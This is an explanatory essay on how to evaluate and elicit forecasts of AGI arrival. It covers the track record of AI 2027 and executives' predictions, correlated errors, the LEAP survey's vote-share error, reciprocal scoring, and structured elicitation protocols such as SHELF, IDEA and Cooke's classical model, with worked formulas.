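The individual results vary widely. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the rate predicted by the forecasting model behind the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the rate in the published graph, which contained an error. The overall score also depends on the averaging method. In the original grading, weighting each prediction equally, instead of grouping them by type first, would have given a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84.

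Dividing the time a scenario allows for progress by its pace score gives adjusted dates. The start of 2027 was 1.75 years after publication, so at 0.65 of the predicted pace, the progress expected by then takes 1.75 / 0.65 = 2.7 years and arrives at the end of 2027. The progress expected by the end of 2027 arrives in mid-2029. With a score of 0.75, the two dates are August 2027 and late 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect somewhat later dates than these because they think the growth of computing power and research staff will slow.

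A score below 1 doesn't prove that the forecasters were too optimistic. As Todd points out, the scenario described the course of events they thought most likely, which came earlier than their median. Forecasts of arrival dates usually have a long tail of late outcomes, so the most likely date comes before the median. Even if the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, events should therefore turn out slower than the most likely course more often than not. The scenario was also among the most accurate forecasts Todd reviewed, although it was much more aggressive than most.

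Leaders of AI companies also tended to predict advances too early. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they said would happen within six months took six to 18 months. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. Six months later this was far from true of the software industry as a whole. It might be judged true of code written inside AI companies, and Amodei didn't specify which he meant. In April 2024 Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human "next year, within two years". No system met that description by April 2026. Both men gave a time frame but no numerical probability, so their forecasts can be counted as hits or misses but can't be checked for calibration. Executives also have a commercial interest in making progress sound close.

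### Many misses, few independent errors

Seven of the forecasts described above predicted slower progress than occurred: the two benchmarks, the time horizon, revenue, AI's share of work tasks, the Olympiad and the unsolved problems. If their errors had been independent and equally likely in either direction, the chance of all seven erring in the same direction would have been 1 in 64. But the errors weren't independent, since a single advance, such as better reasoning over many steps, would affect all seven.

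Statisticians express this as an effective number of observations. If n errors all have the same variance, and each pair has a correlation of ρ, their average is as informative as the average of this many independent errors:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Seven errors with a correlation (ρ) of 0.7 are equivalent to 7/5.2, or about 1.3, independent errors. The 0.7 is an assumption, since nobody has measured the correlation. Adding more benchmarks would hardly help, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.4 here. Having many forecasters doesn't solve the problem either. The thousand or more researchers in the ESPAI sample had read the same papers and seen the same models, so their errors probably had a common cause too.

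Treating the seven outcomes as independent can lead to extreme conclusions. Suppose an expert gave a 20% chance to a world in which AI progresses quickly, and each outcome is five times as likely in that world as in a slower one. After seeing one such outcome, the expert should raise the 20% to 56%. Seeing all seven would raise it to more than 99.99% if they were independent, but to only roughly 67% if together they provide as much evidence as about 1.3 independent outcomes.

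How much faster-than-expected benchmark progress should change an AGI forecast depends on how the forecaster arrived at it. Someone who extrapolated from benchmarks that are now improving twice as fast as expected should halve the remaining time, for example from 24 years to 12. Someone who expected AI to do well on tests but struggle with long projects, or with work whose quality is hard to check, has less reason to change their forecast. Large benchmark gains have so far come with little visible effect on GDP or employment, which supports the second view.

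The results in mathematics count against it to some extent. Todd had expected new insights to be much harder for AI than difficult problems with known answers, but the difference turned out to be small. However, software such as Lean can check a mathematical proof line by line, which gives AI systems clear feedback that they don't get from managing a hospital or negotiating a contract. LEAP's definition of AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation, and most of these have no comparable way to check work.

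The LEAP experts gave their conditional median of 2050 in April and May 2026, after AI had beaten the forecasts for FrontierMath in 2025. They may have already adjusted for those misses, so a reader who moves 2050 earlier because of them could be correcting twice. The solutions to the Navier-Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis came after the survey, so they are a better reason to expect an earlier date in the next one.

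The recent record has too few independent errors to show whether forecasters are biased towards slow progress or are just too sure of their estimates. Public predictions from before 1980 are some evidence for overconfidence, since the people who made them expected faster progress than actually occurred.

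## Testing calibration before the event has happened

AGI has not arrived, so nobody can compare any forecaster's AGI dates with the outcome. Sarma and colleagues add that a good record on other questions may not carry over. A forecaster may be well calibrated on whether an AI system will score above 90% on a named test by next year, but poorly calibrated on when AI will match human intelligence, which is a longer and vaguer question. AI researchers know the subject but have little record as forecasters, while superforecasters have the record but usually not the subject. The RAND team found no evidence about which matters more for AGI. (They also repeat Armstrong and Sotala's conclusion that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from other people's, which rested on mislabelled data.)

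Even the arrival of AGI would be an imperfect test of calibration, because forecasts can influence what they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the forecast that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling. Chip makers planned around it, and Gordon Moore called it more or less self-fulfilling. Similarly, a forecast that AGI will arrive soon may help bring it about by attracting investment.

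Researchers have therefore looked for other things to check in the meantime.

### Scores on nearer milestones

Superforecasters earned their reputation by forecasting things like bond yields and casualties in naval clashes. A reply in the discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030* gives little weight to their 2022 AGI estimates, partly because success in forecasting near-term political events may not generalise to a new technology. It adds that their forecasts of the computing power used for AI had been very wrong.

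Milestones within AI are a closer substitute. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI system would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median date was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. The outcome will show which group was closest, but using it to judge their AGI dates assumes that the same causes drive both milestones. Growth in computing power probably does drive both, but AI's ability to do work whose quality is hard to check may not.

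Two invented forecasters show what a nearer milestone can miss. Both give the eight-hour milestone a 50% chance by the end of 2030, but they disagree about what would follow:

| | AGI by 2045 if the milestone is reached | AGI by 2045 if it isn't | AGI by 2045 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Forecaster B | 20% | 10% | 15% |

Each overall figure is the average of the two before it, because A and B both give the milestone an even chance. They will therefore get the same Brier score whatever happens by 2030, although A thinks AGI by 2045 is four times as likely as B does. They disagree about the step from software to everything else, which the milestone doesn't test. The benchmark results in the previous section have the same limitation.

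Asking for the conditional chances in advance also makes it possible to test whether forecasters later change their estimates as they said they would. If the milestone arrives, A should raise the chance of AGI by 2045 from 60% to about 80%, unless other news makes AGI by then less likely. If a forecaster repeatedly fails to make such changes, nobody should rely on their conditional forecasts.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call the wider problem "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". They also argue that better forecasts would be extremely valuable even if the improvement were limited to forecasts one to five years ahead. On that view, scores on nearer milestones are worth collecting even if they provide little evidence about who is right on AGI.

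### Answers that contradict each other

A coherence check tests whether an expert's estimates are consistent with each other, so it doesn't require knowing the outcome. Suppose an expert gives AGI a 35% chance by 2040 and a 60% chance by 2060, then names 2070 as the year by which the chance reaches 50%. The last two answers conflict, because a chance of 60% by 2060 must have reached 50% by then. The check can't show which answer the expert should change.

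Some contradictions take arithmetic to find. LEAP's median answers were an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it does arrive by then, a median arrival year of 2050. Together these imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so an expert who gave both answers would contradict themselves by answering 60% when asked for that chance directly.

When answers conflict in this way, there is always another set of answers that would score better whatever happens. Take someone who gives a 40% chance by 2040 but only 30% by 2045. Replacing both with 35% improves the total Brier score in every case (lower is better):

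| When the milestone arrives | Score for 40% and 30% | Score for 35% and 35% |
|---|---|---|
| By 2040 | 0.850 | 0.845 |
| From 2041 to 2045 | 0.650 | 0.545 |
| Later or never | 0.250 | 0.245 |

This is the only kind of error in a forecast that anyone can prove before the event.

Plain contradictions are uncommon but not negligible. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) asked 1,479 people to forecast quantities such as oil prices and temperatures. They excluded 72 for giving logically impossible answers to at least two of the ten questions, such as rating a price more likely to be below $60 than below $70.

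Organisers can also check whether groups that were asked different questions gave consistent answers. In the 2023 ESPAI survey, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. A different random group gave a median of 10% for the same outcome caused by people's inability to control AI. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. AI Impacts takes the similar answers as a sign that the result is robust, and infers that researchers put the overall risk at 5% or more, but the same reasoning implies 10% or more. The inconsistency may be small, though, because people tend to round to 5% or 10%, so a slight shift in opinion can double the median.

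Passing a coherence check is much weaker evidence than failing one, because someone who knows nothing about AI could pass by copying any rising curve from a statistics textbook.

### Letting a panel decide when AGI has arrived

A forecast can't be scored without a resolution rule, and no instrument measures AGI. LEAP resolves the question behind its 2050 figure by vote, and more than half of the panellists must agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Experts and superforecasters both gave such a vote an 80% chance, but the superforecasters' median year, if it happens, was slightly earlier, at 2047.

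The vote lets LEAP settle a question that people would otherwise dispute, but it means experts are forecasting when a majority will recognise AGI rather than when AGI will arrive. An expert who expects AGI in 2045, and thinks a majority will take five years to recognise it, should answer 2050. The delay could be long because AI's abilities are uneven. As Sarma and colleagues point out, a system that beats people in 80% of fields may be close to AGI or far from it, depending on what remains. LEAP's definition avoids some of this ambiguity by including every primarily non-physical occupation, but no panellist could test a system in all of them, so votes would rest partly on impressions.

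A footnote in the Institute's own article adds to the uncertainty by giving a different definition: the first year in which a commercial system does better than the best person at nearly all non-physical tasks in people's work. Beating the best person is harder than beating someone at the 90th percentile, but the footnote sets no cost limit, and a system could meet this definition while failing at a whole occupation.

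The panel also has to exist when the vote is needed, but the Institute has planned LEAP's surveys only through 2028, and the question runs to 2100. If a successor panel holds the vote, its members may have different standards. Sceptics might also leave sooner than enthusiasts, which would bring the date forward without any change in AI.

Imagining the Digital Future's *Thoughts on Artificial General Intelligence* reports answers to a similar question, whether there will be scientific consensus by 2040 that AGI has been achieved. Of the respondents, 45% said this was likely, 49% said it was unlikely, and the rest didn't know. The 45% is a share of respondents, which can differ from the average probability they would give. For example, if everyone who answered "likely" meant a 60% chance and everyone who answered "unlikely" meant 10%, their average would be 34%.

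### A share of votes presented as a probability

LEAP's first report, in 2025, made a similar mistake with the three-scenario question that Bouchard criticised. The average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario at the end of 2030, and the report presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

Two experts can both answer 30% even though they assign different probabilities to rapid progress. One thinks rapid progress has a 30% chance, and that the whole panel will recognise it if it happens and nobody will choose it otherwise. The other is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 30% of the panel to call it rapid anyway.

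In general, let p be the probability of rapid progress, a the share of panellists who would choose "rapid" if it happened, and b the share who would choose it if it didn't. Then:

expected share = p × a + (1 − p) × b

The same answer of 23% is therefore compatible with very different beliefs:

| Share choosing "rapid" if it happens (a) | Share choosing "rapid" if it doesn't (b) | Probability of rapid progress (p) |
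|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 70% | 5% | 28% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |

Bouchard spotted the problem, and the blogger titotal analysed it in detail in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. The report's main text presented the answers as the chance of rapid progress, and a footnote presented them as the chance that "rapid" would be the panel's most common choice, but the survey had asked what share of panellists would choose "rapid". In titotal's example, an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance and thinks the panel would pick "rapid" with 90% probability if it happened and 20% if it didn't. The chance that "rapid" wins the vote is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%.

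Respondents may have confused these questions too. The survey question was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, with no reminder at the end of what to estimate. One superforecaster later admitted misreading it. Since nobody knows how many others did, the formula can't recover the panel's real probabilities. People struggle with the same distinction in elections. Participants in a Pew Research Center experiment misjudged a candidate's chance of winning whether the forecast they saw gave the vote share or the probability of winning.

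The Institute corrected the report to state that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. It still defended asking about the panel, arguing that people may disagree in 2030 about how fast progress was, but a vote can be scored. Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, gave the example of Bob, who will call progress rapid whatever happens. Asking Bob how his peers will vote separates their views from his own. Karger also argued that the error had little effect on the report's main findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence.

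titotal accepted that the error didn't invalidate the rest of the report, but replied that a single question can't separate Bob's beliefs about AI from his beliefs about the panel. The suggested remedy is to ask directly for the probability of each scenario, then ask which scenario the panel will choose most often, or how many panellists would recognise rapid progress if it happened. The Institute could score the questions about the panel, and readers would get the experts' own probabilities from the direct one.

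LEAP's 2026 question about AGI avoids the original mistake because it asks for the probability of a majority vote rather than a share. But the 80% is the chance that a panel will agree AGI exists, which may differ from the chance that AGI will exist.

### Rewarding predictions of other forecasters

An outcome decades away is little help to someone who wants to reward careful forecasting now. Reciprocal scoring, which Karger and colleagues tested in 2021, instead scores forecasts against other people's current forecasts. Organisers divide skilled forecasters into separate groups and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to another group's median.

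Rewarding forecasters for matching each other's answers can encourage accuracy if everyone expects the others to be careful. Karger and colleagues imagine three people estimating how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, who win a prize only if their answers match. They could all win by writing 0 without doing any work, or by doing serious research and arriving at 500 million. If they know that at least one of them always does the research, and expect careful work to lead to the same answer, the others have to do it too to win.

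The paper also gives a mathematical version. If α is how much a forecaster cares about the truth, and π is the reward for matching the others, their best answer is:

answer = (α × own estimate + π × expected answer of the others) / (α + π)

In the paper's model, everyone has independent and unbiased information, so a forecaster's own estimate is also their best guess of what the others will say, and the reward doesn't conflict with honesty. AGI forecasters, however, read the same published surveys. Suppose an expert privately expects AGI in 2040 but thinks the other group will follow a survey and say 2055. With α = 1 and π = 3, the expert should answer 2051. The method then rewards conformity, and the organiser doesn't learn that the expert's own estimate is 2040.

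Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on questions about the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, the weather and share prices. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One could win a bonus for accuracy, another for coming close to a panel of superforecasters, and the third by lottery. The scores below are median errors, standardised so that the average of the lottery group is zero and lower is better:

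| Group | People | Error of central estimates | Error across the whole range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored on outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring clearly beat the lottery. People scored this way gave central estimates about as accurate as those of people scored on outcomes (p = 0.40), but their full ranges were somewhat worse (p = 0.03). That is a drawback for timeline estimates, where the range matters as much as the median.

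The test was also easier than one about AGI would be. The superforecasters on the panel had a prize for predicting what would happen, so people who tried to match them were predicting forecasts that were tied to actual outcomes. With AGI, each group would be predicting the forecasts of another group that was also only predicting forecasts.

In a second study, two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters predicted American COVID-19 deaths under different policies. Karger and colleagues report that the forecasters converged on recommendations that still looked sensible in hindsight. The later assessment of the recommendations is useful evidence, but the convergence isn't, because the method rewards forecasters for converging.

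Karger and colleagues recognise that forecasters might ignore private information, and propose large teams whose members share what they know. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But whoever finds it must also persuade enough teammates to move the median. The most valuable private information about AGI may be what laboratory staff know about unreleased systems, which they usually can't share.

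A survey about digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience, shows how poorly experts can predict their peers. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 people how likely such minds were by 2040, and what the median answer in their own expert group would be:

| Group | People | Average prediction of the median | Actual median |
|---|---|---|---|
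| Digital minds researchers | 18 | 42% | 50.5% |
| AI research and policy experts | 18 | 32% | 50% |
| Philosophers and other academics | 20 | 33.2% | 35% |
| Forecasters | 7 | 30.4% | 15% |
| No specific expertise | 4 | 32% | 31.5% |

Only the AI experts' error was statistically significant, and the last two groups were too small to test properly. Caviola and Saad suggest that social pressure may discourage people from stating early dates openly, so their colleagues underestimate how common such views are. The survey may also have attracted people who expect digital minds soon.

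The AI experts and the forecasters differed by 35 percentage points in their own estimates, but by less than two in their predictions of their peers' estimates. If the organisers had collected only the predictions, they would have missed most of this disagreement. They asked for both, and used the accuracy of the peer predictions to help decide how much to pay each participant.

### Whether AI researchers should be asked at all

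These methods all assume that experts' forecasts are worth testing. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object that ESPAI treats researchers as having "privileged access to relevant knowledge" about the future. They argue that surveys of predictions hide the uncertainty and diversity that are normal in science. Based on research on other technologies, they expect the people closest to a technology to be more uncertain than those one step removed. They therefore surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers mainly about their present attitudes and worries.

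Their survey mostly avoids prediction, but it did ask whether AGI is inevitable, and 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. The question gave no definition of AGI and no date, so nobody will ever be able to score the answers.

AI Impacts, which runs ESPAI, gives the best reply. It argues that governments can't avoid guessing about the future, because a decision to hurry or regulate a technology depends on a guess about its benefits and harms. Where no trustworthy model exists, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. AI Impacts accepts that the survey answers are rough estimates, and that researchers disagree so widely that most of them must individually be quite inaccurate.

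This justifies asking researchers, but it doesn't show that their dates are better than those of other informed people. The criticism about hiding the diversity of answers applies mainly to readers who quote only the median, since ESPAI also publishes the spread. Nearer milestones can help test whether researchers have useful knowledge about timing. LEAP's eight-hour software tasks will provide one comparison, because the experts and the public gave median dates seven years apart.

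## Methods for asking experts and combining their answers

Anyone organising a survey of experts must choose how to put the questions, whether to let the experts talk to each other, and how to combine their answers into one curve. Researchers in engineering, ecology and medicine have developed structured protocols for this. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, reviewed the evidence behind three of the best known, which organisers have used in more than a hundred commissioned projects. They knew of no experiment large enough to show which protocol works best, so the case for each rests mainly on evidence about its individual steps.

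In all the protocols, each expert first answers privately, so that a senior or talkative colleague can't set everyone else's starting point. The protocols differ in the steps that follow.

### Consensus, revision and discussion

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) aims to produce a single curve that the whole group accepts. According to SHELF's website, Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley of the University of Sheffield developed it. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) lists the steps. The experts receive training, tell each other about their backgrounds, and give private estimates. A facilitator fits a curve to each person's estimates and shows the curves to the group. The group discusses the differences and then agrees on one curve.

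The experts agree on what a "rational impartial observer" would think after hearing the discussion and seeing all the evidence, though their own beliefs may still differ. For example, a laboratory researcher who expects AGI in 2032 and an economist who expects it in 2070 could both accept that such an observer would put the chance of AGI by 2035 at 25%.

SHELF also changes the question format halfway. The outline of *Expert knowledge elicitation with SHELF* (O'Hagan, 2023) indicates that individuals may answer with quartiles, the values that divide their probability into four equal parts, while the group answers with probabilities. *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation* (2017) reports that probabilities suit a group discussion better. This could be a problem for AGI, because AI researchers put HLMI about twice as far away when asked for probabilities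 as when asked for dates. The group's curve might therefore be later than its members' curves only because the format changed.

There is little evidence on SHELF's accuracy. Hanea and colleagues know of one study that scored it, in which the group's judgement was better than the first estimates of its three members. In a 2024 report on healthcare decisions, *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, Soares, Colson and colleagues warn that seeking consensus may make the final range too narrow. SHELF's imaginary observer is meant to guard against this, because an observer who has heard experts disagree should remain uncertain.

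In the Delphi method, experts answer without discussion, see a summary of the group's answers, and may revise their own, usually over several rounds. Organisers expect the answers to converge, but Soares and colleagues found no settled definition of consensus. For single values, organisers have used thresholds from 51% to 80% agreement. The European Food Safety Authority's version doesn't need a definition because it stops after a fixed number of rounds and averages the results. In one application, three melanoma specialists estimated how often the cancer would spread in certain ways, saw each other's anonymous answers and reasons, and answered once more.

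Experts in a Delphi survey may converge only because they are moving towards the same number, as they might after reading the same published forecast. If they share their reasons as well as their numbers, they can at least learn from each other's reasoning.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds discussion to Delphi but doesn't seek consensus. In *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues recommend 10 to 20 people with varied backgrounds. Each person researches the question and answers privately. The facilitator then shows everyone's answers under code names and asks what could make the true value higher or lower. After the discussion, everyone answers again in private, and the organiser averages the second answers.

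For quantities, IDEA asks four questions in a fixed order: the lowest plausible value, the highest, the best guess, and how sure the expert is that the truth lies between the first two. Because experts choose their own level of confidence, the organiser stretches or shrinks the intervals to a common level, such as 80%:

new lower limit = best guess − (best guess − lowest) × 80 / stated confidence

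new upper limit = best guess + (highest − best guess) × 80 / stated confidence

Suppose an expert gives 2032 and 2080 as limits for AGI, 2045 as the best guess, and 60% confidence that the true date lies within the limits. The formula then gives an 80% interval from about 2028 to 2092. If the expert were only 50% confident, the interval would start in 2024, which has already passed, so the organiser would have to cut it off at the present. The formula is only a rough aid for comparing answers, and experts can correct the result in the second round.

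IDEA has been better tested than SHELF. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) asked people to forecast 14 measurements on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and the density of a coral-eating starfish. The researchers could later score 13 of them. Seventy-six people, randomly divided into eight groups, took part in the first round, and 58 of them completed the second. The typical group's 80% intervals contained 69% of the outcomes before discussion and 77% afterwards, without becoming wider.

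That improvement amounts to capturing one more outcome out of 13. The discussion may not have caused it, because no comparison group revised its answers without discussion. The median participant changed their best guess on only three questions, but about two-thirds of a typical participant's changes brought the guess closer to the truth. Some of the largest gains came from people who had misread a question, which is also a risk when asking about a term as loosely defined as AGI.

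In the reef study, neither years of experience nor self-rated knowledge predicted accuracy, and averaging all 58 people's estimates gave no better results than the groups of five to nine. A survey of thousands is useful for finding out what a field thinks, but a small, varied panel may forecast just as well.

### Weighting experts by their test answers

SHELF, Delphi and IDEA usually treat every expert as equally reliable. Roger Cooke's classical model instead gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions from their own field. The organiser knows the answers to these questions, or will know them soon, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives three values, with a 5%, 50% and 95% chance that the truth is lower. Each expert's weight is then proportional to a product:

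weight ∝ calibration score × information score

The three values divide the possible answers into four sections. For a calibrated expert, the truth should fall below the lowest value 5% of the time, in each middle section 45% of the time, and above the highest value 5% of the time. With N questions, the model measures how far the observed shares s are from these expected shares p:

D = 2N × Σ s × ln(s / p)

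The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by chance, found from the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. *Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* describes it as a p-value. A score near 1 means the results fit the expert's stated probabilities well, and a score near 0 means the results would be very unlikely if those probabilities were right.

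The information score is higher when an expert gives narrower ranges. It is the sum Σ p × ln(p / r), averaged over the questions, where p is the probability assigned to each section and r is the share of the whole plausible range that the section covers.

Take two invented experts, Ada and Ben, who answer the same ten questions. Ben's intervals are half as wide as Ada's:

| | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
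| Truth below the 5% value | 0 | 2 |
| Between the 5% and 50% values | 5 | 3 |
| Between the 50% and 95% values | 4 | 3 |
| Truth above the 95% value | 1 | 2 |
| Calibration score | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Share of plausible range inside the interval | 40% | 20% |
| Information score | 0.55 | 1.15 |
| Product of the two scores | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Final weight | 76% | 24% |

(The information scores assume that each expert's interval sits in the middle of the plausible range, with the 50% value at its centre.)

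If Ada gives AGI a 20% chance by 2040 and Ben gives it 50%, equal weights produce a combined estimate of 35%, while Cooke's weights produce 27%. Calibration affects Cooke's weights far more than information does. If six of the ten answers had fallen outside Ben's intervals, three on each side, his calibration score would have dropped to 0.002 and his weight to about half a percent.

There is good evidence that experts need testing. Colson and Cooke, in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, report on 33 applications between 2006 and March 2015, in which fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate. Chance doesn't seem to explain the differences between experts. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) examined this possibility, which they call the random expert hypothesis, and found that random variation could not produce differences as large as those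 in the real panels.

It is harder to show that the weights improve forecasts. Performance weights beat equal weights in all but one of the 33 applications, but they were tested on the same questions used to set them. A fairer test sets the weights with some of the questions and scores the forecasts on the rest. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke 2013) discusses attempts by several authors to do this. In a study of whether Asian carp would establish themselves in Lake Erie, performance weights did somewhat worse on questions that were not used to set them, but still beat equal weights.

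The result of a test of Cooke's method can depend on how researchers split the questions. If they leave out one question at a time, an expert who did badly on that question looks better without it and so gets more weight in answering it, which biases the test against Cooke's method. If they leave out half the questions, the weights depend on only a handful of answers.

Hanea and colleagues conclude that performance weights usually do better than equal weights, but note that simple averages often do well and that little is known about what makes a good test question. Soares and colleagues add that performance weights may favour an expert who is well informed but biased.

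For AGI, the main difficulty is choosing the test questions. Questions about next year's benchmarks only weakly test long-range forecasting. Their outcomes also tend to move together, but the calibration score treats them as independent. One year of unexpectedly fast progress could put six outcomes outside an expert's intervals, and counting them as six independent misses could remove nearly all of that expert's weight.

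### Which step corrects which fault

An organiser can borrow individual steps without adopting a whole protocol. The evidence for them is uneven:

| Step | Fault it targets | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for extremes before the best guess | Anchoring on the best guess | Standard advice, hardly tested |
| Let experts choose the range and rate their confidence in it | Overconfidence, influence of the organiser's categories | Overconfidence fell in one line of research |
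| Ask in both formats and discuss any conflict | Format effect | No direct test |
| Show reference cases after the first answer | Anchoring on background figures | No direct test of the order |
| Train experts first | Several biases | Mixed, and untested within these protocols |

All the protocols that Soares and colleagues compared ask for the earliest and latest plausible years before the best guess. An expert who starts with a best guess of 2045 may choose limits too close to it, whereas one who starts with the limits has to think about how AGI could come very early or very late. A version of this idea is that bounds improve estimates of a single event's probability, which Hanea and colleagues call a "sensible but insufficiently tested intuition". The limits could also become anchors themselves. An expert who has just written 2150 as the latest plausible year may think 2060 is early. Organisers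 could test for this by asking a random half of the panel for the best guess first.

Letting experts choose the range has better support. In work cited in Hemming and colleagues' guide to IDEA, experts were less overconfident when they rated their confidence in their own intervals and the organiser then rescaled the intervals. This fits the laboratory finding that people are better at judging a given range than at producing one for a fixed level of confidence. Letting experts choose also keeps the organiser from suggesting a range, as LEAP's organiser may have done with its three scenarios.

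Asking each expert in both formats exposes contradictions that ESPAI can't detect, because it gives the two formats to different groups. But if an expert's answers agree, it may only be because the expert calculated the second from the first. Using different years in the two sets of questions, with other questions in between, makes this calculation harder.

Choosing whether to show experts reference cases before or after their first estimate involves a trade-off. IDEA withholds background data until the discussion because experts may anchor on numbers they see, even irrelevant ones. This gives the organiser an independent first estimate and a record of how much the data changed it. But the reef participants rarely changed their best guesses, so reference cases shown after the first estimate may come too late to influence experts. Asking each expert to explain why AGI should take more or less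 time than the reference cases would at least make them use the comparison, as the students in Buehler's experiment had to.

The benefit of training is similarly uncertain. The workshop for software developers greatly reduced anchoring, but it wasn't a randomised trial, and Hanea and colleagues found no formal proof that training works within structured protocols.

### Conditional questions

Conditional questions, like those put to the two invented forecasters in the previous section, show whether experts disagree about what will happen soon or about what would follow. Let E be some earlier event, such as AI matching human researchers. Then:

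P(AGI) = P(E) × P(AGI if E) + P(not E) × P(AGI if not E)

In a pilot, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters about a threefold acceleration in AI progress. They defined this as effective compute growing by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute is a measure that counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power.

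The experts' median chance was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. The organisers then asked what the chance would be if AI systems turned out to be better than human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects. The experts' median became 20.5% and the superforecasters' 18%, so the gap shrank from 12 percentage points to 2.5. The forecasters would have learned little from AI systems beating people at day-long research tasks, because many already expected that by 2027.

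Nearly all the movement came from the superforecasters. Taken at face value, the experts' medians imply that they either were almost sure AI would manage month-long projects or thought this would make little difference to acceleration. But medians from eight people needn't satisfy the formula, and METR treats the results as only suggestive. The experts weren't a representative sample, and some participants seem to have understood the definition of acceleration differently.

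In the pilot, the experts and superforecasters disagreed much more about the effects of faster AI than about whether it would come. For each of four extreme events, which included disasters on the scale of COVID-19 and a halving or doubling of world energy use in one year, the experts gave a median chance of over 18%, and the superforecasters less than 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates when told to assume a threefold acceleration, but the gap remained.

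Conditional questions can thus reveal the source of a disagreement, but the pilot can't show that they make forecasts more accurate. Long chains of conditions also magnify small errors. If AGI requires five steps and an expert gives each an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the overall chance is 33%. Raising each step to 90% makes the overall chance 59%.

### Models with published inputs

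A forecaster can also build a model that calculates the date. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (April 2026) revised such a forecast for the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Their milestone, the automated coder, arrives when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030.

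They named the changes responsible. They switched to a newer version of METR's time horizons and added results for three recent models. Kokotajlo shortened the horizon's estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened it to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon that an automated coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years of work to one.

A simplified calculation shows how much such inputs matter. Suppose the horizon starts at 1.5 hours, doubles at a steady rate, and a year of work is 2,000 hours. Reaching three years of work takes 12 doublings, or 66 months at the old rate and 48 at the new one. Lowering the requirement to one year of work reduces the 48 months to 42. The faster doubling shortens the time by 18 months, and the lower requirement by another 6. The real model is more complicated, and its medians moved by about a year and a half.

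A reader who thinks three years was the better requirement can restore it and see how the result changes, which isn't possible with an expert's unexplained answer of 2028. But the modeller still chooses the inputs, and those choices can be anchored like any other estimate. Kokotajlo lowered the requirement because Claude Opus 4.6 was impressive, not because anyone had measured what an automated coder needs. Someone who had started at ten years might have lowered it only to three.

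The AI Futures Project's August 2026 update provides another example. It added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. If u is the uplift now, the simple version assumes that u − 1 doubles at a steady rate until u reaches the level of an automated coder. Kokotajlo's medians were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a final uplift of 20:

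months until automated coder = 5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (u − 1)) = 5 × log₂(19) ≈ 21

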